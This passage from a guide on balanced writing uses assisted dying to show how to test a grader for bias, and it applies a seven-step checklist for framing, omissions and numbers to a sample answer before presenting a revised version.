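A developer can at least test the grader for bias. The developer could take a good answer about assisted dying and make two copies, leaving out of one the fact supporters care about most and out of the other the fact opponents care about most. If the grader lowers its score much more for one copy, it is biased. Supporters and opponents would have to agree that the two omissions are equally serious, which is also a value judgment, but one that both sides can see and argue about.

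### A checklist for one answer

A writer can combine these methods on a small scale. The following answer consists of sentences that seem acceptable one at a time:

> Some places let a doctor prescribe or give a lethal drug to a patient who asks for one. In Oregon, 92% of the patients who died this way in 2023 were concerned about losing autonomy. Poor and disabled people in Oregon and the Netherlands were no more likely than others to have an assisted death. In 2024, 51 of every 1,000 people who died in Canada had an assisted death, and 949 did not. Supporters say that a ban forces some patients to suffer, and opponents say that safeguards can't detect every case of pressure.

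The checks go from single clauses to the whole answer, and the last two need other people or further conversations.

1. *Label every clause as a factual claim, a report of someone's view, a value judgment or a mixed claim.* The answer passes, because the contested claims in the last sentence belong to supporters and opponents.
2. *Imagine the opposite result for each finding.* The sentence about poor and disabled people fails, because it lacks the cautions that a careful writer would have attached to the opposite finding.
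3. *Read the words as a newcomer would.* "Lethal drug" is clear. But a newcomer would think that patients themselves reported their concerns, when their doctors did. She might also think that doctors in Oregon can inject the drug.
4. *Ask what true fact each side would miss.* Opponents would miss the 43% of Oregon patients who were concerned about being a burden, and the belief that doctors should never help to end a life, however good the safeguards. Supporters would miss the fact that most of the patients were already receiving hospice care. As it stands, both research findings in the answer help supporters.
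5. *Turn round every number, comparison and order.* The Canadian figure gives both frames but has no comparison. It also comes from a different year and a broader law than the Oregon figure, which the answer doesn't mention.
6. *Ask the same question from both sides.* A tester could ask "Why do we make dying people suffer?" and then, in a new conversation, "Why would we let doctors kill patients?" If the assistant gives the 92% to one user and the 43% to the other, it is adopting their frames.
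7. *Show the answer to people on each side.* They should say whether it fairly includes their view and, separately, whether anything in it is false or missing. The writer should check every alleged error against the source, even if only one person reports it.

After the first five checks, the answer might read:

> Some places let a doctor prescribe or give a lethal drug to a patient who asks for one. Supporters say that dying people should have this choice, and that a ban forces some of them to suffer. Some opponents believe that doctors should never help to end a life. Others fear that patients will ask under pressure that safeguards don't detect. In Oregon, patients must be terminally ill and must take the drug themselves. Doctors there reported that 92% of the patients who died this way in 2023 were concerned about losing autonomy, and 43% about being a burden. Many had both concerns.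 Most were receiving hospice care, and few saw a psychiatrist. A 2007 study found that disabled people in Oregon and the Netherlands were no more likely than others to have an assisted death. Critics dispute some of its findings, and death rates can't show whether anyone felt pressure. In 2023, assisted deaths made up fewer than 10 of every 1,000 deaths in Oregon and 47 of every 1,000 in Canada, where the law covers more people and clinicians can give the drug.

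This version is about twice as long, and it still contains values. It treats patients' reasons and the risk of pressure as more relevant than the cost of care or the effect on doctors, which it leaves out. It reports a disputed study with caveats, though a writer who required stronger evidence would have dropped it. It presents supporters' views first. It gives the two sides similar space, which suits people who see a dispute between reasonable views and offends those who see a grave wrong on one side. A writer could change any of these choices, but the new choice would also express a value. If a reader asks, she can explain how she made her choices.
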